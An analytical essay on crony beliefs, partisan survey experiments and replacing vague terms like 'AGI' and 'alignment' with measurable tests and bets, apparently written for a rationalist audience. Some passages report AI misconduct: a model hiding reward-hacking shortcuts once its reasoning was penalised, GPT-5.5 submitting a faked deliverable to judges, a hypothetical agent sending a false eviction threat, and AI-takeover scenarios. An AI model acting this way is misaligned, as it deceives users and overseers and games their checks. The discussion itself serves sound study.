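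Crony beliefs feel like any others, so Simler suggests looking at how a person treats them. He expects them to be abstract, or hard to act on in ways that benefit the believer. People will tend to give them the benefit of the doubt, talk about them a lot, sound too confident about them, and avoid betting on them. He thinks the best sign is strong emotion, such as pride in the belief or anger when someone questions it. A parent who thinks a daughter's soccer game starts at six is grateful to a neighbour who says it starts at five, but people are seldom so grateful when they are corrected about gun control.

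All these signs can have other causes. A person may refuse a bet because they disapprove of gambling, or because they suspect the other side knows more. A man whose sister died of measles may be furious when someone calls the vaccine useless, and good evidence supports his belief that it works.

Simler goes too far when he accuses nearly all his readers of holding a crony belief about climate change, whatever they think about it. He argues that hardly anyone benefits in practice from being right, except for a few people such as insurers or those who move away from the Florida coast, so the rewards must be social. But most people also believe that Saturn has rings, which brings them neither practical benefits nor approval. They learned it from sources they trusted and have had no reason to drop it. Some people surely got their beliefs about the climate in the same way. Simler is more convincing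 when he warns that an outsider can't tell for certain why a person adopted a particular belief.

### Clothes, prices and credences

Simler credits the idea that beliefs have two functions to Robin Hanson's essay "Are Beliefs Like Clothes?" Hanson points out that people dress for warmth in harsh weather and for appearance in mild weather. He thinks they likewise want accurate beliefs when a mistake would hurt them, and care more about the impression their beliefs make when it wouldn't.

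The economist Bryan Caplan describes something similar as "rational irrationality". People enjoy some beliefs more than others, and they allow themselves the enjoyable ones when being wrong does them little harm. Suppose a voter's favourite policy would cost her $10,000, and her vote has one chance in ten million of deciding the election. On average, voting for the policy costs her a tenth of a cent, so she has almost no financial reason to find out whether it works. Caplan's theory doesn't require an audience, since people can enjoy a belief in private.

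The philosopher Dan Williams argues in "Socially Adaptive Belief" that people form some beliefs, without realizing it, because of how others will treat them for holding those beliefs. Others might catch them if they only pretended, so on his account they are sincere, unlike the dragon's owner.

Another philosopher, Neil Van Leeuwen, thinks that many religious people have an attitude he calls religious credence, which differs from factual belief. A factual belief guides a person in every setting and changes in response to evidence, while a religious credence guides them mainly in certain settings, such as worship, and is much less affected by evidence. Someone could therefore have a religious credence that there is a dragon in the garage and a factual belief that the garage is empty.

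Neil Levy's *Believing in Shmeliefs* examines a related view, that people who profess bizarre things mistake their imaginings for beliefs. Levy answers that some of these people are insincere, and that the content of people's beliefs can explain much of the other evidence for an attitude distinct from belief. For example, a woman who thinks God answers prayers in ways nobody can foresee will not expect any particular prayer to work, however firmly she believes.

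Philosophy Talk's *Beliefs Gone Wild* mentions philosophers who doubt that crony beliefs can exist, because they think belief aims only at truth. The rationalist taboo deals with this objection, since people can ask what someone says, expects, and would bet on without using the word "belief".

These theories predict different responses when people are paid for correct answers. A fan who is only cheering could give the true answer at once. Caplan's voter would think harder. Someone who sincerely believes a falsehood would still give the same answer and expect to be paid.

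### Paying people to answer correctly

A 1988 survey asked Americans how unemployment had changed since 1980. Ronald Reagan, a Republican, had been president for most of that time, and unemployment had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%. More than 80% of strong Republicans said it had fallen, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) tested whether people really believe the answers they give to questions like this.

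They asked a representative sample of Americans five questions about the economy in 2004, on topics such as the unemployment rate and the size of the federal debt, and asked another representative sample five questions in 2008. They offered some people, chosen at random, $1 for each correct answer in the first survey and $2 in the second, and limited the time so that people could not easily look up answers. They measured bias as the percentage of answers that were wrong in the direction that suited the person's own party, minus the percentage that were wrong in the other direction.

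| | Errors that suit own party | Correct | Errors that don't | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 39.6% | 32.3% | 28.1% | 11.5 points |
| Payment | 34.8% | 36.5% | 28.7% | 6.1 points |

Payment reduced the bias by 5.4 points, or almost half, but the standard error was 2.6, so the true reduction could be anywhere from almost zero to about 10 points. Most answers were still wrong because people didn't know the facts.

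In 2008 the researchers also told an unpaid group that the questions had right and wrong answers and that it was "really important" to be accurate. That group's bias was 3.4 points, compared with 3.8 for the paid group and 9.9 for people who received neither payment nor the appeal. The appeal reduced bias about as much as payment did, so many people had probably been treating the questions as requests for an opinion. Both methods worked mainly on people who knew a lot about politics, who were the most biased when given neither.

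Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, ran two similar experiments and found that paying people for correct answers shrank the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by slightly more than half. In the second, they also paid people for answering "don't know", and the gap shrank further. To see why this might happen, suppose a correct answer earns a dollar and "don't know" earns 30 cents. Anyone who gives their best guess less than a 30% chance of being right will earn more on average by answering "don't know". Some of the original gap therefore came from people who knew they were guessing. Caplan, who had long argued that weak incentives make people irrational about politics, wrote in a blog post, *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, that the size of the effects surprised even him.

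### What the payments reveal

A person who changes their answer for money may have known the truth and withheld it, which political scientists call cheerleading. Or they may have had no answer ready and guessed from whatever came to mind, which tends to flatter their party. This is called congenial inference. A Democrat who has never looked up the unemployment rate may assume it is high because a Republican is president. If someone pays her for a correct answer, she may think more carefully and guess lower. She wasn't lying the first time, and the true figure would have surprised her. Only the cheerleader resembles the dragon's owner in claiming one thing while expecting another. In *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (2019), John Bullock and Gabriel Lenz concluded that partisan gaps often do not reflect sincere differences in belief, but that their cause is hard to determine.

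Some people give answers they can see are false. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009 and Donald Trump's in 2017, and asked which showed more people. Obama's crowd was obviously bigger, but 15% of Trump's voters chose the photograph of Trump's, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters.

Researchers have found less insincerity when they ask about political rumours. In *Telling the truth about believing the lies*, Berinsky (2017) tried several ways to discourage insincere answers among Republicans who said that Obama was a Muslim and Democrats who said that people in the government knew about the September 11 attacks in advance. He found at most limited evidence that these answers were insincere.

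In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, Graham and Yair (2022) tested whether people who said fraud decided the 2020 presidential election believed it. They urged people to be honest, gave them other ways to express their feelings, and let them bet on predictions that the claim had inspired. They also ran a list experiment, in which one group sees a list of statements and another sees the same list plus a sensitive statement. Each person reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages were 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of people would agree with the sensitive statement, but no individual would have revealed a view on it. They concluded that nearly everyone who endorsed the fraud claim seemed to believe it, although only about half of them were confident.

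Matthew Graham later reanalysed 44 studies containing 242 survey questions. PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* reports that he attributed about a quarter of the partisan gap to people giving more partisan answers than they believed. Bullock and colleagues had found more than half, perhaps partly because they left out questions on which unpaid Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers. Dolan's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (2025) describes another study, in which Graham paid people for accuracy about the economy after the 2024 election and found no evidence that their partisan answers were insincere.

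Prior and colleagues called their results "good news for democracy", because voters who know an unwelcome fact can act on it. Ariel Malka and Mark Adelman dispute this in *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022). They find the evidence of insincerity on divisive subjects limited and ambiguous, and argue that people often use partisan beliefs as interchangeable ways to justify a loyalty that hardly changes. A Democrat who admits for money that unemployment fell under a Republican can still say that wages matter more, and vote as she always has. Their argument is a good reason not to infer how people will vote from what they say when paid, and the payment experiments did not measure votes.

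Payments and bets can help show whether people expect what they say, but not why they expect it. A man may accept the fraud claim because all his friends do, bet on it in good faith, and lose. So a refusal to bet is some evidence of belief in belief, but someone who is willing to bet may still hold the belief for its social rewards.

### Beliefs that pay in commitment

Some people object that comfort, solidarity or motivation can be a good reason to hold a belief. These benefits are not evidence that the belief is true, as we saw with the patient who finds comfort in believing that an illness has a purpose. But motivation complicates this, because people's confidence in a project can affect whether it succeeds.

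In *Believing In* (2024), Anna Salamon, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality with Galef and others, describes an early test session. She asked volunteers to write down something they believed, planning to ask what they would see if it were true. They wrote things like "the environment", "kindness" and "respecting people". At the time, she took this as a sign that they didn't know beliefs were supposed to be predictions. She now thinks they were doing something different and useful. Believing *in* something is like pledging money to a crowdfunding campaign, which helps the project happen, whereas a prediction is like a bet that can't affect the outcome. A woman who says she believes in her bakery means, roughly, that she is putting effort into it and expects further effort to be worthwhile.

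In a comment on *Believing In*, Salamon says that such statements "pay a different and well-defined kind of rent". The speaker commits to a project and predicts that it will repay the investment. The prediction is an ordinary one, and it would be wrong if the bakery lost money.

She also describes aiming to finish a difficult email in three hours while expecting it to take longer. The target helps her decide how long to spend on each sentence. It does no harm unless she gives it to a colleague who is waiting for the email and needs a forecast.

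A reader of *Little Echo*, a 2025 essay that discusses Salamon's idea, offers a harder case. Some friends want to start a band, but they think it's worth starting only if the overall chance of success is at least 50%. They put the chance at 70% if everyone stays and almost zero if anyone leaves. The reader suggests that they might build trust if each of them declared "I'm certain we'll succeed", since anyone who then quit would be embarrassed.

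Suppose the band has four members, and each independently has a 10% chance of losing heart and leaving. The chance that all four stay is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If they have a 70% chance of success when everyone stays, their overall chance is 0.7 × 0.66, or about 46%, and they shouldn't start. If they promise one another to stay for a year, and this cuts each person's chance of leaving to 2%, the chance of success rises to about 65%. They can make that promise and still say their chance is 65%. The reader admits that false certainty has drawbacks. It might mislead other people about the music business, or keep the band going after every member has privately given up on it.

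*Little Echo* says humanity will probably not survive advanced AI, yet it repeats an old slogan of American soccer fans, "I believe that we will win." It also quotes Yudkowsky's rule, "Beliefs are for being true. Use them for nothing else." A person can follow this rule and still chant the slogan, as long as nobody mistakes it for a forecast.

Salamon distinguishes believing in something from deception by asking whether a statement would still have its intended effect if listeners could see how the speaker came to make it. A baker passes this test if she tells investors, "I'm giving this two years, and I think we have one chance in three," but not if she says "We can't lose" while privately doubting it. One LessWrong reviewer thinks that believing in a project, as Salamon describes it, combines an ordinary belief that the project is worth the effort, a public commitment, and some self-deception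 about deadlines. The first two parts seem right, and people can judge each of them separately. The email shows that they don't need to deceive themselves about deadlines.

Commitments can also provide much of the solidarity that people want from shared beliefs. A friend can say "I'll stand by you" without saying "I know you're innocent." Comfort is harder to replace, because the patient is comforted only by thinking that the illness really has a purpose. Some people will reasonably decide not to question such a belief, but they shouldn't rely on it when choosing a treatment.

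### A check list

Since outsiders can seldom tell why someone holds a belief, these checks work best on one's own.

1. Name a test that you expect the belief to pass. Be suspicious if you can think only of reasons why tests would fail.
2. Separate any commitment from the prediction. Say what you will do, then say how likely you think it is to work.
3. Consider a bet with someone who knows no more than you do. If you are 95% sure, you should be willing to risk $18 to win $1, unless you object to gambling or can't afford to lose.
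4. Imagine answering in private, after someone has told you that accuracy is important. Notice whether your answer changes.
5. List the people who would be pleased if you changed your mind, and those who would be disappointed.
6. Compare how you feel when someone corrects you about this with how you feel when they correct you about the time of a train.
7. Ask what you would do differently if the belief turned out to be false. If you would only look for another argument for the same conclusion, the belief is probably not your reason for accepting it.

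Simler doubts that people can solve the problem alone, because anyone who gives up a crony belief also gives up its rewards. He recommends joining a community, such as LessWrong, whose members judge one another by how accurate their beliefs are. But the members may start to reward whatever they think an accurate person would believe, so they should check their most popular beliefs too.

The main limit of the list is that a socially rewarded belief can still be true. Doctors who say that smoking causes lung cancer win the approval of other doctors, and smoking does cause lung cancer. Social rewards affect how much other people can learn from someone's belief. Suppose a person would have an 80% chance of accepting a claim if it were true and a 20% chance if it were false. Their acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the claim. If their friends reward the belief so strongly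 that these chances rise to 95% and 90%, the ratio falls to about 1.06. Their acceptance is then almost no evidence for the claim, but it is not evidence against it.

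## Replacing "intelligence", "AGI" and "alignment" with things that can be observed

Two people can't bet on whether AGI will arrive before 2030 until they agree on what would count as AGI. "Intelligence" and "alignment" cause similar trouble. People arguing about AI can often find out where they disagree by avoiding all three words, a technique called the rationalist taboo, and instead saying what they expect AI systems to do.

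### Three definitions of intelligence

Psychologists have a fairly clear use for "general intelligence". People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so one score helps predict how a person will do on a test they haven't taken. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without referring to this work. They have their own definitions, which lead them to observe different things.

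Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn this into a score:

Intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V

The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. V is a system's expected reward in an environment, between 0 and 1, and K is the length in bits of the environment's shortest description. Simpler environments count for more, so one with a 10-bit description has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit description. A chess engine scores very low because it is useless at nearly everything except chess. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since there are infinitely many environments and no general method of finding the shortest description of each. So people have to test a system on a sample of environments, and they may disagree about whether the sample was fair.

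The computer scientist François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can raise a system's skill with more training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. By that definition, if two programs play a game equally well, but one needed a hundred practice games and the other ten million, the first is more intelligent. His ARC-AGI test gives a system a few example patterns of coloured squares, and the system must complete a new one. OpenAI's o3 model did far better on it than earlier models. But *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (Science News) reports that o3 cost about $30 per puzzle in one setting and about $3,000 in another, so judging its efficiency requires knowing the cost as well as the score.

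Yudkowsky defines intelligence by how well a system steers events towards the outcomes it prefers. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) he measures this in bits. Suppose a delivery company has 1,024 possible routes. A planner that finds the best route scores 10 bits, because only one route in 1,024 is that good. A planner that finds the 32nd best scores 5 bits, because one route in 32 is at least that good. The score depends on which outcomes people count as possible, and calculating it requires knowing what the system is aiming for.

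This definition does lead to a clear expectation. Yudkowsky points out that someone watching the chess champion Garry Kasparov play a weaker opponent can confidently predict that Kasparov will win, but can't predict his moves, because anyone who could would play as well as he does.

Two people who disagree about whether a chess engine is "really" intelligent can ask how many kinds of task it does well, how much practice it needs to learn a new one, and how reliably it achieves its goals against opposition. They will probably agree on all three answers. For someone worried about AI, the third question matters most, because a system that reliably achieves its goals against opposition could be dangerous even if it learned slowly and at great expense.

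### How definitions of AGI come apart

OpenAI's charter defines "AGI" as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, lists several other definitions. They differ on whether AI must match or surpass humans, and on whether it must do so at all mental tasks or only most of them. Chollet again asks whether a system can learn new skills efficiently.

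Toner expects long gaps between the dates when AI satisfies different definitions, because its abilities have turned out to be "jagged", far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. She says it once seemed possible that the differences between definitions would hardly matter. If AI had progressed evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it might have met them all at about the same time.

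The gaps were wide in November 2026. That month Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. The same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported tests of six models, including the newest public Claude, on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. An earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), included graphic design and planning research projects, and the best models scored 65%.

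"AGI" is therefore failing the way "blegg" fails when a furry blue egg turns out to contain palladium. An employer who hears that a job applicant can prove famous theorems will reasonably expect the applicant to be able to plan a small project, but can't safely expect that of an AI model with the same ability.

Two founders of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, use "AGI" for different things. Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did a few years later. Legg uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks most people can typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder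 Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Most people would meet Legg's standard but hardly any would pass Hassabis's test, so one man's forecast could come true many years before the other's, even though the two sound alike.

### Milestones that could replace "AGI"

Toner advises anyone who predicts that AGI will change everything to name the milestone they think will cause the change and explain why. One milestone she suggests is a self-sufficient AI population, which Cotra proposed in early 2026. This is a set of AI systems that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would need robots to repair power stations, mine quartz and manufacture chips. Cotra chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy themselves.

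She thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten, by early 2036. She expects many people who say AGI is already here would find this forecast crazy, so it exposes a disagreement that the word "AGI" can hide.

The milestone is vivid but hard to check, because nobody will remove all the humans to see whether the systems survive. A claim that they *would* survive resembles Peirce's claim about the diamond that nobody ever scratched. Cotra expects a period when people still do a few jobs in the AI industry and no one knows how replaceable they are. People who want to settle a bet will have to choose events on the way to self-sufficiency.

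Legg's minimal AGI is easier to test. He suggests first testing a system on a large collection of mental tasks that ordinary people can do. If it passes, a team spends a few months trying to find any such task at which it fails. By November 2026, Legg had raised his stated chance of minimal AGI before 2028 to 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) breaks AGI down into ten abilities that psychologists test in humans, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means matching a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories.

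The separate scores are more informative than the total. A model with zero for memory storage and full marks for everything else would score 90%, which sounds nearly human, but it couldn't learn a new job over several weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues also say they don't measure economic value or physical skills, so their score can't settle an argument about unemployment. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that their definition also doesn't specify whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted.

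The nonprofit METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. It times skilled humans on a set of mostly software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, explains that this measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can work alone. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

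This is a good subject for bets because people can forecast how far the number will rise. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecasts for software engineering felt much too conservative. METR's November figure was close to her median but came from different tasks, so anyone betting against her would have needed to agree with her beforehand on which tasks counted.

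Betting on the rate of growth is safer than betting on the level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by 10% or more. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from 27 hours to about 270 in a year. If it doubles half as often, it will reach only about 86 hours. Two people who hold those views could bet on whether it passes 150 hours by November 2027.

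They should not assume that the winner will also be right about ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) looks at the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and compares estimates based on METR's horizons with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR also tried tasks that need judgement. Its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

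*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing AI on what OpenAI calls "economically valuable work". It uses 240 projects, most of them from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. The projects include architecture, video production and game development, and the median project took a human 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

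| Date | Best result | Model or agent |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | Manus |
| July 2026 | 16.1% | Claude Fable 5 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 |

The November result is from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The July result is from *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The article also shows why the terms of a bet should specify the test conditions. In that round, Claude Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, while the other models could spend only $50. When the index's creators tried AI judges, the judges overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a faked picture of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the model itself.

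Even a score of 100% would not show that AI could do all remote work, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve dealing with people and work, such as search engine optimisation, whose results take time to appear.

Each of these replacements gives two people something to bet on, though they may still have details to settle:

| Replacement | A possible bet | What to settle first |
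|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient AI | Robots run a chip factory for a month before 2031 with nobody on site | Whether people may help remotely |
| Minimal AGI | Before 2028, a team searches for two months and finds no ordinary mental task that a system fails | Who is on the team, and what counts as ordinary |
| Ability scores | A model scores at least 8 out of 10 for memory storage by the end of 2027 | Whether the model may keep notes |
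| Time horizon | METR reports more than 150 hours by November 2027 | Which set of tasks to use |
| Remote Labor Index | An agent completes 80% of the projects by the end of 2027 | The budget, and who judges the work |

The same person could reasonably bet yes on the last row and no on the first, but nobody could tell that if the person had only said "AGI is coming soon".

### Four meanings of "alignment"

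Suppose a landlord tells an AI agent to make a tenant pay her overdue rent by Friday. People who want the agent to be "aligned" may hope for different things.

An obedient agent may send the tenant a false threat of eviction if that is the quickest way to get the money.

An agent with intent alignment tries to do what the landlord wants. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used "alignment" in this sense in 2018. The agent would work out that the landlord doesn't want to be sued, and try to write a lawful letter. It might get the law wrong and still be aligned, because Christiano's definition concerns what a system is trying to do, not how well it does it.

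An agent with good values also cares about the tenant. It might suggest letting the tenant pay in instalments, and it would refuse to send a false threat even if the landlord understood the risk and insisted.

Measured conduct is what an agent did when somebody checked, for example that it made a false threat in 2 of 500 test cases.

We can tell obedience, intent alignment and good values apart by choosing cases in which they lead to different behaviour. A landlord who asks for a false threat without realising that it is illegal separates obedience from intent alignment, and one who knows and insists separates intent alignment from good values. But the results of those tests are also measured conduct, and people who call a model aligned usually want to predict what it will do in untested situations or when it has more power. Two people can agree about all 500 cases and still expect different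 behaviour in those situations.

A measure of a model's conduct can also improve when the conduct does not. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) gives an example. Models in training sometimes take shortcuts, getting credit for a task without doing it as intended. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Afterwards, the number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%. This would count as a great improvement if good conduct were defined as rarely writing about taking shortcuts.

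But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had made the reasoning a worse guide to what the model was doing. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### Loose words in contracts and law

Vague terms in a contract can have large financial consequences. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) describes a clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in the company. If OpenAI's nonprofit board declared that it had achieved AGI, Microsoft's access to later technology would be restricted. Microsoft was reportedly trying to get the clause removed. The clause also gave people at OpenAI a financial reason to be wary of a clear definition, and some of them debated whether publishing a paper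 on how to measure AI progress would make it harder for the company to declare AGI.

The companies had apparently tried to be more exact. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that they had agreed to count AGI as achieved when OpenAI developed systems that could earn $100 billion in profit. Accountants can check a profit, but this test has little to do with general intelligence, since a narrow product that sold well could pass it. Under a new agreement in October 2025, a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI could no longer decide alone, but the experts would still need criteria for recognizing AGI.

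On 29 September 2026, a US executive order made official language less clear by telling federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that the order did not change the legal definition, so the same rules apply to the same systems. The new name gives no reason to expect different performance from any of them, such as a spam filter catching more spam.

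The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the older name, "artificial intelligence", has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that its inventors chose it partly to attract funding. But "superintelligence" had been useful. Toner recommends it for AI far smarter than humans in most or all ways, because today's systems are still far enough from that for the vagueness not to matter. Someone who now reads that companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence can't tell from the name whether they have promised anything about AI that capable. A legislator who wants to restrict such machines will have to spell out which abilities the law covers.

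### When to keep a vague word

Toner doesn't object to vague words in general. She compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single object from far away. Twenty years ago, when computers could filter spam or read postcodes but not both, "AGI" was a clear enough term for systems that could do many things. She thinks it stopped being useful when AI advanced enough to satisfy some definitions but not others.

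Dropping a word can also help people avoid a subject. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super-useful term". Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told Goldman that this was a way to avoid regulation, and compared Altman to a cocaine salesman saying it was unclear whether cocaine was a drug. Tegmark is right that OpenAI could stop using the term without changing what it was building, though his suspicion doesn't make the term any clearer. Critics can respond by naming the abilities that worry them.

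Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues warn in *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-star Goal of AI Research* that a shared word can create an "illusion of consensus", in which people seem to share a goal and so never discuss which goals are worth pursuing. They recommend being highly specific. This is good advice for anyone designing an experiment or a contract, but a specific definition may leave out what made people care about the vague term. Cotra acknowledges this problem with her own milestone, self-sufficiency. AI systems might take control of the world while still relying on humans for physical work, so someone who watched only for self-sufficiency could miss a takeover.

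"Alignment" is worth keeping as a name for the worry, but with more exact words for each test. People can then ask how likely a reassuring result would be if the worry were justified. Suppose a model with good values has a 95% chance of passing a set of tests, and a model that has only learned what testers look for has an 80% chance. A pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 in favour of good values. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the tests should now be about 54% sure that the model has good values, even if the developer calls the result proof of alignment.

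## What a theory of AI catastrophe should predict before the catastrophe

The AI doom claim is that superhuman AI built by anything like current methods would probably kill humanity or permanently disempower it. Tests of today's models can make people a little more or less confident about those models, but the claim is mainly about machines that nobody has built. If it is true, people will find out too late to act on it.

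The years before the catastrophe may not help anyone decide between competing views either, because those views can predict the same observations. In 2021 Yudkowsky compared his expectations with those of Paul Christiano, who also takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. Yudkowsky expected fairly ordinary years followed by a sudden end, while Christiano expected smooth growth that would transform the world more gradually. But both would forecast the next few years by extending current trends, and so would many people who expect no catastrophe.

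### Catastrophes without observers

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that a theory of AI catastrophe is true and a 50% chance that AI is harmless. If the theory is true, there is a 40% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2035, so she gives that outcome a 20% chance overall. Nobody would survive that outcome to learn that the theory was right. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2035, she should lower her confidence in the theory from 50% to 37.5%.

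These figures obey the conservation of expected evidence, since 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 37.5% = 50%. But only one of the two results leaves anyone alive to observe it, so everyone who checks in 2035 will have a reason to trust the theory less, even if it was true and they were lucky.

According to the anthropic shadow argument, survivors should ignore their survival altogether when estimating risk, because they could not have observed anything else. This implies that people can't infer much about the risk of nuclear war from the fact that nobody has fought one since 1945. Richard Ngo, who was working on AI governance, asked whether the argument had any force when he and Yudkowsky discussed nuclear weapons online in late 2021. Yudkowsky was happy to do without it, and Carl Shulman, a researcher who had joined them, called such claims "always dumb".

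Neither gave a reason, but the philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad suggests one. If fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss, he has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he could not have lived to observe the alternative. Surviving until 2035 would be much weaker evidence, because the theory gave people a 60% chance of it. Accidents that don't kill everyone are more useful, because survivors can observe them.

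### Predicting the end without the path

When asked for predictions about events before the catastrophe, Yudkowsky has said that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps leading to them. LessWrong members argued in 2024 about whether this was an excuse, and his defenders offered several examples.

One example was a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is 2^(−60), or less than one in a billion billion. Another was the climate, which scientists can forecast for 2100 although they can't forecast the weather two months ahead. A third was the chess engine Stockfish, which will beat any human with moves that no human can foresee.

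The chess example comes from Yudkowsky's point that people can predict that Kasparov will win without being able to predict his moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he measures how much better he thinks Kasparov is than an opponent by the probability he puts on final positions that Kasparov has won, compared with draws and losses. He makes a similar point about a friend driving him to the airport through a strange city. He can predict where they will end up without being able to predict a single turn, because he knows that his friend wants him to catch his flight and can find the way.

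So people can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps. But in each example, earlier observations justify their confidence, and they can check their progress along the way.

Physicists know the atom's half-life because they have watched many others like it decay. If they start with 1,000, they expect about 500 to be left after one minute and 250 after two. Even a single atom provides evidence while they wait. If they initially thought it equally likely to be this unstable kind or a stable one, and it has not decayed after five minutes, they should now think there is about a 3% chance that it is unstable.

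Climate scientists who forecast 2100 almost always forecast 2040 and 2070 as well, and they have to assume something about emissions in each decade. Comparing the climate in 2100 with the weather in two months means comparing an average with a single day. It would be fairer to compare the climate in 2100 with the climate in 2040, which is usually no harder to predict.

Chess ratings are based on games the players could have lost. Under the usual formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points, and anyone can look up whether such players do. A passenger whose friend is driving him to the airport can't predict the next turn, but he should expect the distance on his phone's map to shrink over time. If the airport is farther away after half an hour, he should start to doubt his friend's intentions or sense of direction.

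### What to expect in the middle

One participant in the 2024 discussion suggested as a general rule that knowing how something will end usually implies some predictions about the middle that are specific to the theory, though it doesn't let people predict everything. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth should be able to say where it will appear in the sky next month, but need not know its colour. People who predicted that COVID-19 would infect millions within five months also had some idea of how many it would infect within two.

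A theory about why AI will kill people doesn't have to include a date for self-driving cars, so a wrong date counts little against it. But its supporters should be able to say which observations before the catastrophe follow from their reasons. If they expect catastrophe because training gives AI systems goals that nobody intended, they should expect to find unintended goals in some weaker systems, and should say in which tests and how often. If they instead believe that weaker systems will behave well and only much stronger ones will turn against people, good behaviour today is no evidence against them, but they need some other prediction to distinguish their theory from the theory that AI will go on behaving well.

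Another participant objected that the examples assume people already know what state things will settle into. Chemists can often predict a reaction's final products even when the intermediate ones vanish too fast to observe, because they have a well-tested theory and long experience with similar reactions. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about a world with superhuman AI. Even if such a world settles into a stable state, showing that everyone in it is dead requires a further argument.

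The same critic found the chess analogy hard to interpret. Chess has two sides, and one can win only if the other loses. Stockfish's record doesn't settle the critic's questions about why all of humanity would be on one side and every AI on the other, whether an AI would want to win, and whether winning would mean killing everyone or only ending up with more resources.

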